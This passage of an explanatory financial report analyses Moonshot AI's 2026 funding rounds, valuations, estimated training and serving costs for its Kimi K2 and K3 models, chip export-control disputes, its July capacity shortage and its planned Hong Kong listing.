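Moonshot then had more than 10 billion yuan in cash, and Yang was in no hurry to list the company on a stock exchange. But by early May it had agreed to take another $3.4 billion. Together with the Series C, that makes up the $3.9 billion raised in about half a year.

The company has not explained why it raised the money, but the high share price is probably part of the reason. At the Series C valuation, raising $2 billion would have meant selling 32 percent of the company ($2 billion ÷ $6.3 billion). At May's $20 billion valuation, it meant selling 10 percent. A founder who expects to need the money later has good reason to raise it while shares are expensive, because the price could fall.

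Moonshot's computing costs had also grown as it gained customers. TechNode reports that around the time of the letter, the number of paying users worldwide was growing by 170 percent a month and API revenue had quadrupled since November.

### Training is paid for once, serving every day

A developer pays to train a model before it has any customers. Most of the arithmetic usually happens in pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on training methods, applies the standard rule for estimating it to Kimi K2:

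operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, so training K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars for the research group Epoch AI:

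cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The formula is based on the H800, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 percent of that speed. It also assumes a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Deep News' *Yang Zhilin Responds* (2025) reports that Moonshot's team also used H800s, so the formula suits K2 well. It gives a cost of $3.6 million to $17 million.

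The widely reported figure of $4.6 million for K2 Thinking, the reasoning version, falls within that range. Yang told Reddit users that this was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments are a major part of it (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). Other companies' spending supports Yang's point. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing, 12.3 percent of Zhipu's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's.

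One can estimate K3's training compute from the target in Yang's letter. Chen (陈) reports that K3's design and training methods made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. If "ten times" meant ten times K2, Moonshot needed only four times as many operations as for K2, or 1.2 × 10²⁵. K3's model card lists 104 billion active parameters, so that comes to about 19 trillion training tokens, which is plausible given K2's 15.5 trillion.

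| | Low estimate | Middle | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| Rent per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| K2 pre-training | $3.6 million | $6.7 million | $17 million |
| K3 pre-training | $14 million | $27 million | $67 million |

If K3's pre-training took the same share of research computing as final runs did at those three companies, the whole effort cost between $60 million and $700 million. These figures leave out reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training and uses chips less efficiently, but even the top of the range is well below $2 billion.

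Serving costs rise with use, because every request needs new computation. K3 has 3.25 times as many active parameters as K2.6, so each token takes about 3.25 times as much arithmetic. Moonshot's computing needs would therefore more than triple if all its customers switched to K3 and sent as many requests as before.

Serving a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so K3 would use as much computation as its pre-training once it had processed 57 trillion tokens for customers. Suppose, with an invented average price, that customers paid $2 per million tokens. August's revenue of about $83 million would then correspond to 42 trillion tokens, and Moonshot would reach 57 trillion in about six weeks. (In practice it would take longer, because some revenue came from subscriptions and a server can reuse earlier work when a customer sends the same text again.)

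Faster answers cost more to provide because each machine can serve fewer people at once. In *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, tests K3 on simulated agent work. On Nvidia's B300 chips, the cost of a million tokens rises from $0.12 to $0.30 as the speed for each user increases. These costs assume that a large cloud company owns the chips. Moonshot rents its chips, so it presumably pays more.

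If Moonshot had Zhipu's API margin of 24.6 percent, it would have spent about $150 million a year on serving customers at April's annualized revenue and about $750 million at August's, and would have made a gross profit at either level. But it has to arrange for chips before the customers arrive, and it also pays to serve free users. Investors' money can cover those expenses, along with research.

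### How much computing is $2 billion?

At $2 an hour per chip, $2 billion would rent about 114,000 chips for a year. The table assumes that Moonshot spends all the money on chips and runs them day and night. The first three rows use the range of rents in Denain and Wu, and the fourth uses SemiAnalysis's figure for a large cloud company's hourly cost.

| Way of paying | Price | What $2 billion buys |
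|---|---|---|
| Rent H800s, low price | $1.50 an hour | 152,000 chips for a year |
| Rent H800s, middle price | $2.00 an hour | 114,000 chips for a year |
| Rent H800s, high price | $3.00 an hour | 76,000 chips for a year |
| Use B300s at their owner's cost | $2.26 an hour | 101,000 chips for a year |
| Buy B300 servers at the value in disputed loan records | $250,000 a chip | 8,000 chips to keep |

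The rental prices are for training in 2024 and 2025, and a shortage could have raised them since, but the low end still looks possible for a big customer. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the owner's cost of an H200, a later chip of the same generation, at $1.22 an hour in July 2026, so a company renting one out at $1.50 would make a profit.

The last row is much less certain because it relies on the loan records whose accuracy Moonshot has questioned. It divides the servers' value among about 256 chips, which gives $250,000 per chip. Over five years, that is $5.71 an hour before electricity, more than twice the owner's cost in the row above. If the records are roughly right, buying the newest chips for use by a Chinese company is very expensive.

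The $2 billion could rent roughly 100,000 chips for a year. Moonshot reportedly uses about 20,000 through Alibaba, which at $2 an hour each would cost $350 million a year, so the money would cover them for more than five years. The round is large for a company of about 300 people, but OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing alone in 2024, according to an estimate in Denain and Wu. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025.

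### Did the May round pay for K3?

The round probably closed in the second half of June, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. If all the money had arrived on 15 June, Moonshot would have had 31 days to spend it on K3.

At the middle estimate, K3's pre-training would have taken 13.4 million chip-hours, or 28 days on 20,000 chips used for nothing else. The full range of estimates gives 20 to 46 days. According to a newsletter's summary of K3's technical report, Moonshot then trained specialised versions of K3 for three kinds of work at three levels of effort and distilled them into one model. It also had to test the finished model, so the whole process is very unlikely to have fitted into a month.

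Moonshot also didn't need the new money for K3. It had about $1.4 billion at the end of 2025 and raised $1.4 billion more in the two rounds of early 2026, four times the highest estimate above for all of K3's research computing.

The May round came too late to finance most of K3's development, though it may have helped indirectly. Once investors had agreed to put in $2 billion, Moonshot could spend its existing cash more freely. Some investors may also have paid before the formal closing, and the new money could have covered earlier computing if a cloud company billed Moonshot afterwards. The investors mostly financed what came next, and the money was well timed because K3 soon needed far more computing than Moonshot had arranged.

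### The shortage in July

Late on 19 July, three days after K3's release, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Requests in the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and were close to the limit of its computing clusters, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) and TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). Moonshot promised to devote its existing capacity to current subscribers, keep their benefits unchanged, and reopen subscriptions gradually as more computing power arrived.

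The company also split its membership into two plans, one for the Kimi website, app and office tools and another for the programming tool Kimi Code. Subscription Insider's *Moonshot AI Pauses New Kimi Subscriptions to Protect Existing Members* reports that this was meant to help Moonshot allocate its computing capacity more precisely. Programmers who leave an agent running for hours can use far more of it than people who ask a few questions a day.

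Daily sales had risen at least sixfold since the launch, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). Yet Moonshot was turning away customers in the same week that the whole industry was looking at the product.

It is less clear that the shortage shows a lack of money. The May round had closed only a few weeks earlier, and Moonshot was about to complete another. Moonshot said it had underestimated demand, and renting enough chips in advance for a sixfold surge would have wasted money if the surge had not come. Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) saw the pause as a sign of the constraints on Chinese companies in particular. Those constraints are probably part of the explanation, because a company that is free to buy any chip can recover faster from a bad forecast.

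The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes a commentator, Somaia, who says a small laboratory can reduce the computing needed to make a leading model "even if it can't afford to serve one". Other companies could relieve the pressure on Moonshot by serving K3 themselves, but only once Moonshot published the weights, eight days after the suspension.

### Which chips could the money buy?

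Moonshot cannot simply order Nvidia's best chips. American rules bar the sale of Blackwell chips, the newest generation in these accounts, which includes the B300 and the GB300, to Chinese companies. Chinese policy also blocks their import because Beijing wants to build up its own chip industry, as Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* explains. An American official said in February, "we're not shipping Blackwells to China", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

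The rules are looser for the previous generation, Hopper. By early 2026 Washington allowed limited sales of the H200, one of the best Hopper chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites researchers' estimates that Chinese buyers could get just under a million of them, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year. Beijing must also approve the purchases, and in January it let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, according to a Reuters report relayed in Finviz's *Alibaba Backed Moonshot AI Upgrades Its Flagship Model*. Moonshot was not among them, so renting chips from a shareholder was an obvious option.

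Chinese companies can also generally rent restricted chips legally in foreign data centres, although buying them directly would break American rules, according to The Next Web. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in The Decoder that Chinese companies can easily rent GPUs outside China, which makes part of the restrictions pointless.

Along with the allegation about distilling Claude, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on 22 July that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to Quartz (2026). The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that a Chinese official replied that the Americans should respect the facts and stop smearing China's achievements in AI. Moonshot did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about the chips.

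Later reports supported part of the accusation. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips, and two of them said the company wanted more of the chips for Kimi K4, a significantly larger model. According to The Next Web, a person familiar with Moonshot told Bloomberg that the company could get access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia but did not say whether it rented or bought them.

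The 20,000 chips from Alibaba are a separate arrangement. People close to Moonshot identified them as H200s. Alibaba called that claim "completely groundless" in a statement to Reuters but declined to name the chips. Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* goes a little further than other accounts, reporting that Alibaba confirmed renting some Nvidia capacity to Moonshot.

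These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Moonshot could have trained K3 on both Hopper chips from Alibaba and Blackwell chips in Thailand. Alibaba's denial covers only the H200, so it could be true if the cluster uses other Hopper chips. The cluster's location is also unclear. Chinese cloud companies have sometimes gained access to foreign-owned chips overseas and leased the capacity to customers in China.

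The evidence that Moonshot used Blackwell chips is fairly good, though it comes from anonymous sources and a government with an interest in the matter. The evidence that it broke the law is much weaker, because that depends largely on whether it bought the servers or rented time on them. Kratsios's word "acquired" suggests a purchase, but no other account confirms one.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, is formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot have had access to advanced American chips, Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. Officials have also begun preliminary talks about putting Moonshot on the entity list, which would require suppliers to get a licence before sending it American technology. A listing could make foreign data centres reluctant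 to deal with Moonshot, however much cash it had.

### Making mixed chips work together

Moonshot can't choose its chips, so it has to make good use of whatever it can get. *Prefill-as-a-Service*, published in April 2026 by researchers at Moonshot and Tsinghua University, describes a way to serve one model from two different kinds of chips in separate data centres.

It relies on the two stages of answering a request. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, fetching data from memory for each one, so memory speed matters most. Different chips can therefore suit the two stages. But decode cannot start without the KV cache, a large set of intermediate results from prefill. With an ordinary model, one machine reading long prompts can produce it at 60 gigabits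 a second, so operators keep both stages in one data centre with a very fast network.

Moonshot's newer designs produce much less of this data because only about one layer in four uses full attention. In K3, 24 of the 93 layers do. The researchers tested a one-trillion-parameter model of the same type on 32 H200s and 64 H20s (a slower Hopper chip), with an ordinary 100-gigabit connection between the two groups. The H200s processed prompts longer than about 19,400 tokens, which made up half of all requests. The H20s processed the shorter prompts and generated all the answers.

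| | 96 H20s | 32 H200s and 64 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 2.11 | 3.24 |
| Average wait for the first token | 4.4 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Wait exceeded by the slowest tenth | 9.7 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The mixed system handled 54 percent more requests and used only 13 percent of the connection. Sending every prompt to the H200s increased the number of requests handled by just 16 percent, so most of the benefit came from dividing the work well. The researchers measured the speed of the chips but calculated these results with a model of the system, so the gain might be smaller with live traffic.

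Much of the 54 percent also comes from using better chips. The researchers put the gain at about 15 percent at equal cost, which implies that the mixed system cost about a third more and that they priced an H200 at roughly twice an H20. A 15 percent gain would cut the cost of serving a given number of requests by 13 percent, which is useful but would not have prevented July's shortage. The method may be more useful to Moonshot for combining chips it rents in different places. It could also help if China Mobile ever supplied computing power on Chinese chips, though the researchers tested only Nvidia's.

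The experiment also bears on the dispute with Alibaba. Moonshot and Tsinghua had access to at least 32 H200s by April 2026, three months before Alibaba denied supplying any. The paper does not identify the chips' owner, and 32 is far fewer than 20,000.

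## Has the $20 billion price held up since?

By October 2026, the May investors had roughly doubled their money on paper, based on the prices of Moonshot AI's next two private rounds. But Zhipu, a publicly traded company whose market value made $20 billion look moderate in May, had lost about 60 percent of that value by early December. Moonshot's shares will have no open market price until it lists in Hong Kong, which it plans to do in the first quarter of 2027.

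### Two more rounds by October

Moonshot began raising its next round before the May round had closed. On 8 June Bloomberg Law reported early talks about raising up to $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. By the end of June the pre-money valuation was $31.5 billion. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and on 29 July Moonshot confirmed to the Chinese news site The Paper that it had raised more than $3.5 billion at a post-money valuation of $35 billion, according to 东方财富网's *月之暗面完成超35亿美元F轮融资* (2026). That confirmation is stronger evidence than there is for the May price, which came from an adviser to some of the buyers.

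Investors put in far more than Moonshot had asked for. The Paper described the sum as more than three times the target, and *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* gives the target as $1 billion to $2 billion. The two accounts agree if the target was near the lower figure. (The $45.2 billion in that headline is the same $35 billion, converted to Singapore dollars.)

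聯合新聞網's *G輪集資好搶手 月之暗面估值暴增1.7倍* cites a source who credits K3 with the rise in Moonshot's valuation. K3's release can't explain the rise to $31.5 billion, because the press reported that price more than two weeks before the release. Moonshot kept to that price even while new customers were overloading its servers, so anyone who invested in late July paid the pre-launch price. K3 probably explains why so many investors wanted to join and why the following round was so much more expensive.

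On 22 July, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) described the plan for two rounds in quick succession. A week later, Moonshot was asking for a valuation of $50 billion before new money. At that price, the July investors would have a paper gain of 43 percent almost as soon as their round was complete.

On 5 August a source told the STAR Market Daily that places in the new round had suddenly become scarce. Investors had to pay by 15 August, and only institutions managing at least $500 million could appear directly on the shareholder register, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面Kimi启动Pre-IPO融资，估值达500亿美元* (2026). Another source had told The Paper that the round might close within a week.

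The round took longer to close. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) described it as still open on 3 September. In early October, Bloomberg's sources said it had closed at a valuation of about $50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Unwinding the offshore structure could have caused the delay, but demand may also have been weaker than the sources claimed in the summer.

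### What were the May shares worth?

The gain per share, worked out as for the earlier rounds, was:

- May to July: $31.5 billion ÷ $20 billion = 1.575
- July to the last private round: $50 billion ÷ $35 billion = 1.43
- both steps together: 1.575 × 1.43 = 2.25

On this basis, the $200 million that Long-Z reportedly invested in May was worth $450 million. But the October report doesn't specify whether the $50 billion was pre-money or post-money. Moonshot had asked for $50 billion pre-money in July. The STAR Market Daily's report also estimated that the round would raise nearly $6 billion if Moonshot sold the customary 10 percent of the company. Selling 10 percent would raise $5.6 billion at $50 billion pre-money but only $5 billion at $50 billion post-money, so the estimate fits the pre-money reading better.

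If investors had bargained the price down and $50 billion was the post-money figure, the existing shares were worth $45 billion, again assuming a sale of 10 percent. The multiple for the second step is then 1.29 and the total multiple is 2.03, which makes Long-Z's $200 million worth about $405 million.

Headlines suggested a larger gain. 聯合新聞網 reported a 170 percent rise, from a valuation of $18 billion in April to $50 billion. That figure counts the $5.5 billion that investors added in the May and July rounds as if it were growth in the value of the old shares.

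These gains were all unrealized, because Moonshot must approve any sale of existing shares. Even after a listing, foreign investors who moved into the Chinese company would probably have to wait 12 months before selling. If Moonshot listed in February 2027, they could sell in February 2028, at the price then.

Dilution also raised the valuation at which a May investor would break even. Moonshot sold a 10 percent stake in July's round and probably about as much in the last private round, so a 1 percent stake bought in May would have shrunk to 0.81 percent. For that stake to be worth the $200 million it cost, Moonshot would have to be valued at $24.7 billion. If it listed at $20 billion, the May investors would have lost 19 percent, even though the valuation would match May's.

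### A higher multiple, then a lower one

The table compares each price with Moonshot's latest reported annualized recurring revenue (ARR) at the time. It treats the last round's $50 billion as a pre-money figure and assumes the sale of a 10 percent stake.

| Round | Post-money valuation | Latest reported ARR | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | $20 billion | $200 million, April | 100 |
| July | $35 billion | $300 million, mid-June | 117 |
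| Last private round, as offered in July | $55.6 billion | $300 million, mid-June | 185 |
| Last private round, as closed by October | $55.6 billion | $1 billion, August | 56 |

(If the $50 billion was post-money, the last multiple is 50.)

July's investors probably got the best price of the three rounds. At the time, they seemed to be paying more for each dollar of revenue than investors had in May, but they could see that K3 was selling well, and the July valuation was only 35 times August's ARR.

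Buyers in the last private round took a greater risk. When Moonshot first sought a $50 billion valuation, the only evidence that its revenue could support that price was a few days of K3 sales. If the sixfold jump in daily sales after the launch had lasted, ARR would have risen from $300 million to $1.8 billion, but it was $1 billion in August. Either early demand faded, or Moonshot lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted to pay.

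By October, revenue had grown about fivefold since April and the multiple had fallen by almost half, which is what the May investors needed. Moonshot expects ARR of $2 billion by the end of the year, which would reduce the multiple to about 28, but the latest figure supporting that forecast is from August.

### The plan to list in Hong Kong

LatePost reported on 2 September that Moonshot had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. TechNode reported that the filing was an A1, the form that starts the exchange's review. Moonshot's sponsors, the banks that check the company's disclosures and vouch for it to the exchange, are China International Capital Corporation, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs. Bank of America later joined as overall coordinator.

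Moonshot reportedly hoped at first to raise $3 billion, and The Business Times reported in July that the listing was expected "as soon as 2026". By October the target had risen to $5 billion and the expected date had moved to the first quarter of 2027. The South China Morning Post also reported a plan for an additional listing in Shanghai, but according to 联合早报, a source told the STAR Market Daily the same day that this was untrue.

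A $5 billion offering would be larger than any Hong Kong listing of 2026 except the $7.8 billion sale by Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical parts for data centres. To raise $5 billion, Moonshot would have to sell 9 percent of the company if investors valued it at $50 billion before the new money, or 17 percent if they valued it at $25 billion, about the May investors' break-even point.

Moonshot also needs clearance from China's securities regulator. Mainland companies that listed directly in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026 waited a median of 187 days for it. If Moonshot applied in Beijing at about the same time as in Hong Kong, a median wait would end around 8 March, leaving little time to list before the quarter ends.

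Some companies wait much longer. Kunlunxin, the chip business of the search company Baidu, filed confidentially for a $2 billion Hong Kong listing in January and expected approval in the summer. It was still waiting in November, according to The Standard's *Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlunxin may defer HK IPO in 2027* (2026). The Straits Times, citing The Information, reports that Chinese regulators have opened a data-security investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek. It is unclear whether this will affect the timing or the price.

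### The fall in AI shares

The market Moonshot hopes to enter had been falling for months. In *China's $1.7 trillion AI rout*, Yu and Hsu calculated that companies in three Chinese technology indexes lost $1.7 trillion in value between the end of June and late November. They cite high valuations, price wars, the cost of developing AI and American limits on chips as reasons. Shares of Zhipu, which now trades as Z.AI, fell more than 85 percent from their June peak, and MiniMax's shares fell below their January issue price in November, according to The Straits Times.

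The sell-off began before Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, but the debut made it worse. Anthropic and its shareholders sold a record $119.5 billion of stock, and the shares rose 17 percent on the first day. The next day, before New York opened, Zhipu fell 7.2 percent and MiniMax fell 10.8 percent in Hong Kong. Mainland Chinese shares were by then in their sixth straight day of losses. Anthropic then fell almost 9 percent and the Nasdaq fell 5.3 percent, according to City News Service's *Global Tech Selloff Snares Chinese Stocks Amid Doubts About the AI Boom*.

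Even after that fall, Anthropic was worth about 70 percent more than in its May funding round, although part of the increase was new cash. Investors had become much more pessimistic about the two Chinese developers whose shares they could trade, but they had not given up on AI developers in general.

Prices have been volatile since then. On 24 November, Zhipu's shares rose as much as 15 percent in the morning but were down 3 percent before noon, with HK$2.9 billion (about $370 million) of stock traded, National Business Daily reported. The shares closed at HK$379.20 on 1 December, compared with a peak of HK$2,980, and fell nearly 6 percent the next day, according to *Z.AI Aktie* (2026). That page puts the company's value at about HK$185 billion on 1 December, which implies roughly $22 billion after the next day's fall.

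### Moonshot against Zhipu

The table compares Moonshot's latest price at each date with Zhipu's market value. The June figures come from Dina (2026), *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*, and the September figures come from China Money Network.

| Date in 2026 | Moonshot | Zhipu | Moonshot as a share of Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | $20 billion | $55.9 billion | 36% |
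| 8 June | $30 billion, in talks | $80 billion | 38% |
| 3 September | $50 billion, round still open | $66 billion | 76% |
| 2 December | $50 billion, from the last private round | about $22 billion | about 230% |

In May and June, Moonshot's price stayed at a little over a third of Zhipu's, as one would expect if investors were using Zhipu as a guide. After K3, that ratio no longer held. On 9 October, 金融界's *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (2026) contrasted Moonshot's $50 billion valuation with the deep falls in its listed rivals' shares, and asked how much longer investors would pay extra for scarce AI shares.

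K3 may justify some of the difference, but revenue does not. Zhipu's annualized revenue for August was about $1.6 billion, compared with Moonshot's $1 billion. At $22 billion, Zhipu was worth about 14 times that revenue. The next table shows what $100 invested in Moonshot in May would be worth, after dilution, at Zhipu's multiple and at the 50 times revenue implied by Moonshot's last price.

| Moonshot's ARR | At 14 times ARR | At 50 times ARR |
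|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $57 | $203 |
| $2 billion | $113 | $405 |

At Zhipu's multiple, the May investors would lose 43 percent if Moonshot's ARR stayed at $1 billion and make a small profit if it reached $2 billion. The comparison is rough because Zhipu's revenue has probably changed since August, and some of that revenue comes from models installed on customers' own machines. But Zhipu's share price is probably better evidence than it was in May, when investors could trade only about 4 percent of its shares. Many other shareholders have been free to sell since the summer.

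Moonshot first asked for its $50 billion price in July, and the price has not had to change with the market since. Private investors were still willing to pay for Chinese AI in the autumn. In October DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan, well above its first target of 50 billion, according to people cited by The Straits Times. IT之家 put the completed round in November at 100 billion yuan or more. But DeepSeek is better known, so its success doesn't show that Moonshot could still get $50 billion.

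### Can Moonshot still list on time?

On 3 November the Financial Times reported that China's securities regulator had informally told investment banks to pause new listings until markets recovered. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *China regulator tells banks to pause IPOs*. The mainland CSI 300 share index had fallen 8.5 percent in October, its worst month in more than a decade. 联合早报 notes that Chinese authorities have slowed listings in weak markets before to keep new shares from drawing money away from existing ones.

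If there was a pause, it did not stop all listings in Hong Kong. Companies had raised HK$388 billion there by 3 November, according to The Standard, and about HK$408 billion by 30 November, according to 联合早报's *年内港股IPO募资总额已突破4000亿港元* (2026). The two counts may differ slightly in method, but they suggest that companies raised around HK$20 billion ($2.6 billion) in November, a little over half of what Moonshot wants to raise in a single sale.

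One of the new offerings came from Changzhou Microintelligence, an industrial robot maker that had withdrawn its listing in October because of market conditions. It tried again in November with a target of up to HK$584.9 million, 27 percent less than before, and allowed for a further price cut, according to The Standard's *Changzhou Microintelligence seeks up to $584.9m in revived Hong Kong IPO*. The offering was far smaller than Moonshot's, but it shows the kind of concession sellers were making.

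Mint's *Hong Kong’s Bear Turn Leaves Mega Stock Listings Under Water* reports that eight of the year's ten Hong Kong listings above $1 billion were trading below their offer price by the end of November. Innolight was down about 39 percent. Shares rallied after China's cabinet promised support for the market on 27 November, but the cabinet also promised stricter checks on companies that want to list. Maxence Visseau, an investment manager in Dubai, expects plenty of companies to try to list in 2027, but at lower prices.

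Two other Chinese AI companies, StepFun and the computing-power supplier Infinigence, have already halted their plans to list in Hong Kong. They did so after China's anti-corruption agency announced on 24 November that it was investigating Shanghai's party chief, Chen Jining. Business Standard's *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall*, a Reuters report of 4 December, says that regulators are reviewing technology investments linked to Chen. The report doesn't name Moonshot, which is based in Beijing. However, Shanghai state funds reportedly own some of Moonshot's shares, and analysts expect the case to slow approvals for technology companies more widely.

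Moonshot's growth is also less certain than it was in the summer. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for renting Chinese companies large numbers of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot is particularly exposed because it prefers foreign providers for training. If it lost access to them entirely, the gap between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more. One source estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027.

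A delay to K4 would affect the price because Moonshot's biggest jumps in revenue followed new models. It would also mean going public while K3 and its updates faced newer competitors. Yu and Hsu report that by late November, none of the top ten models on the Artificial Analysis index was Chinese. Providers that already rent such chips to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February, to get licences. That deadline falls in the middle of the quarter in which Moonshot hopes to list.

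Some investors worry that the turbulence will lower Moonshot's valuation or delay the sale, according to wallstreet-online, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Moonshot can probably afford to wait, since it raised $3.5 billion in July and perhaps $5 billion or more in the last private round. Waiting would let it avoid selling shares at a low price, but the May investors would have to wait longer to sell theirs.
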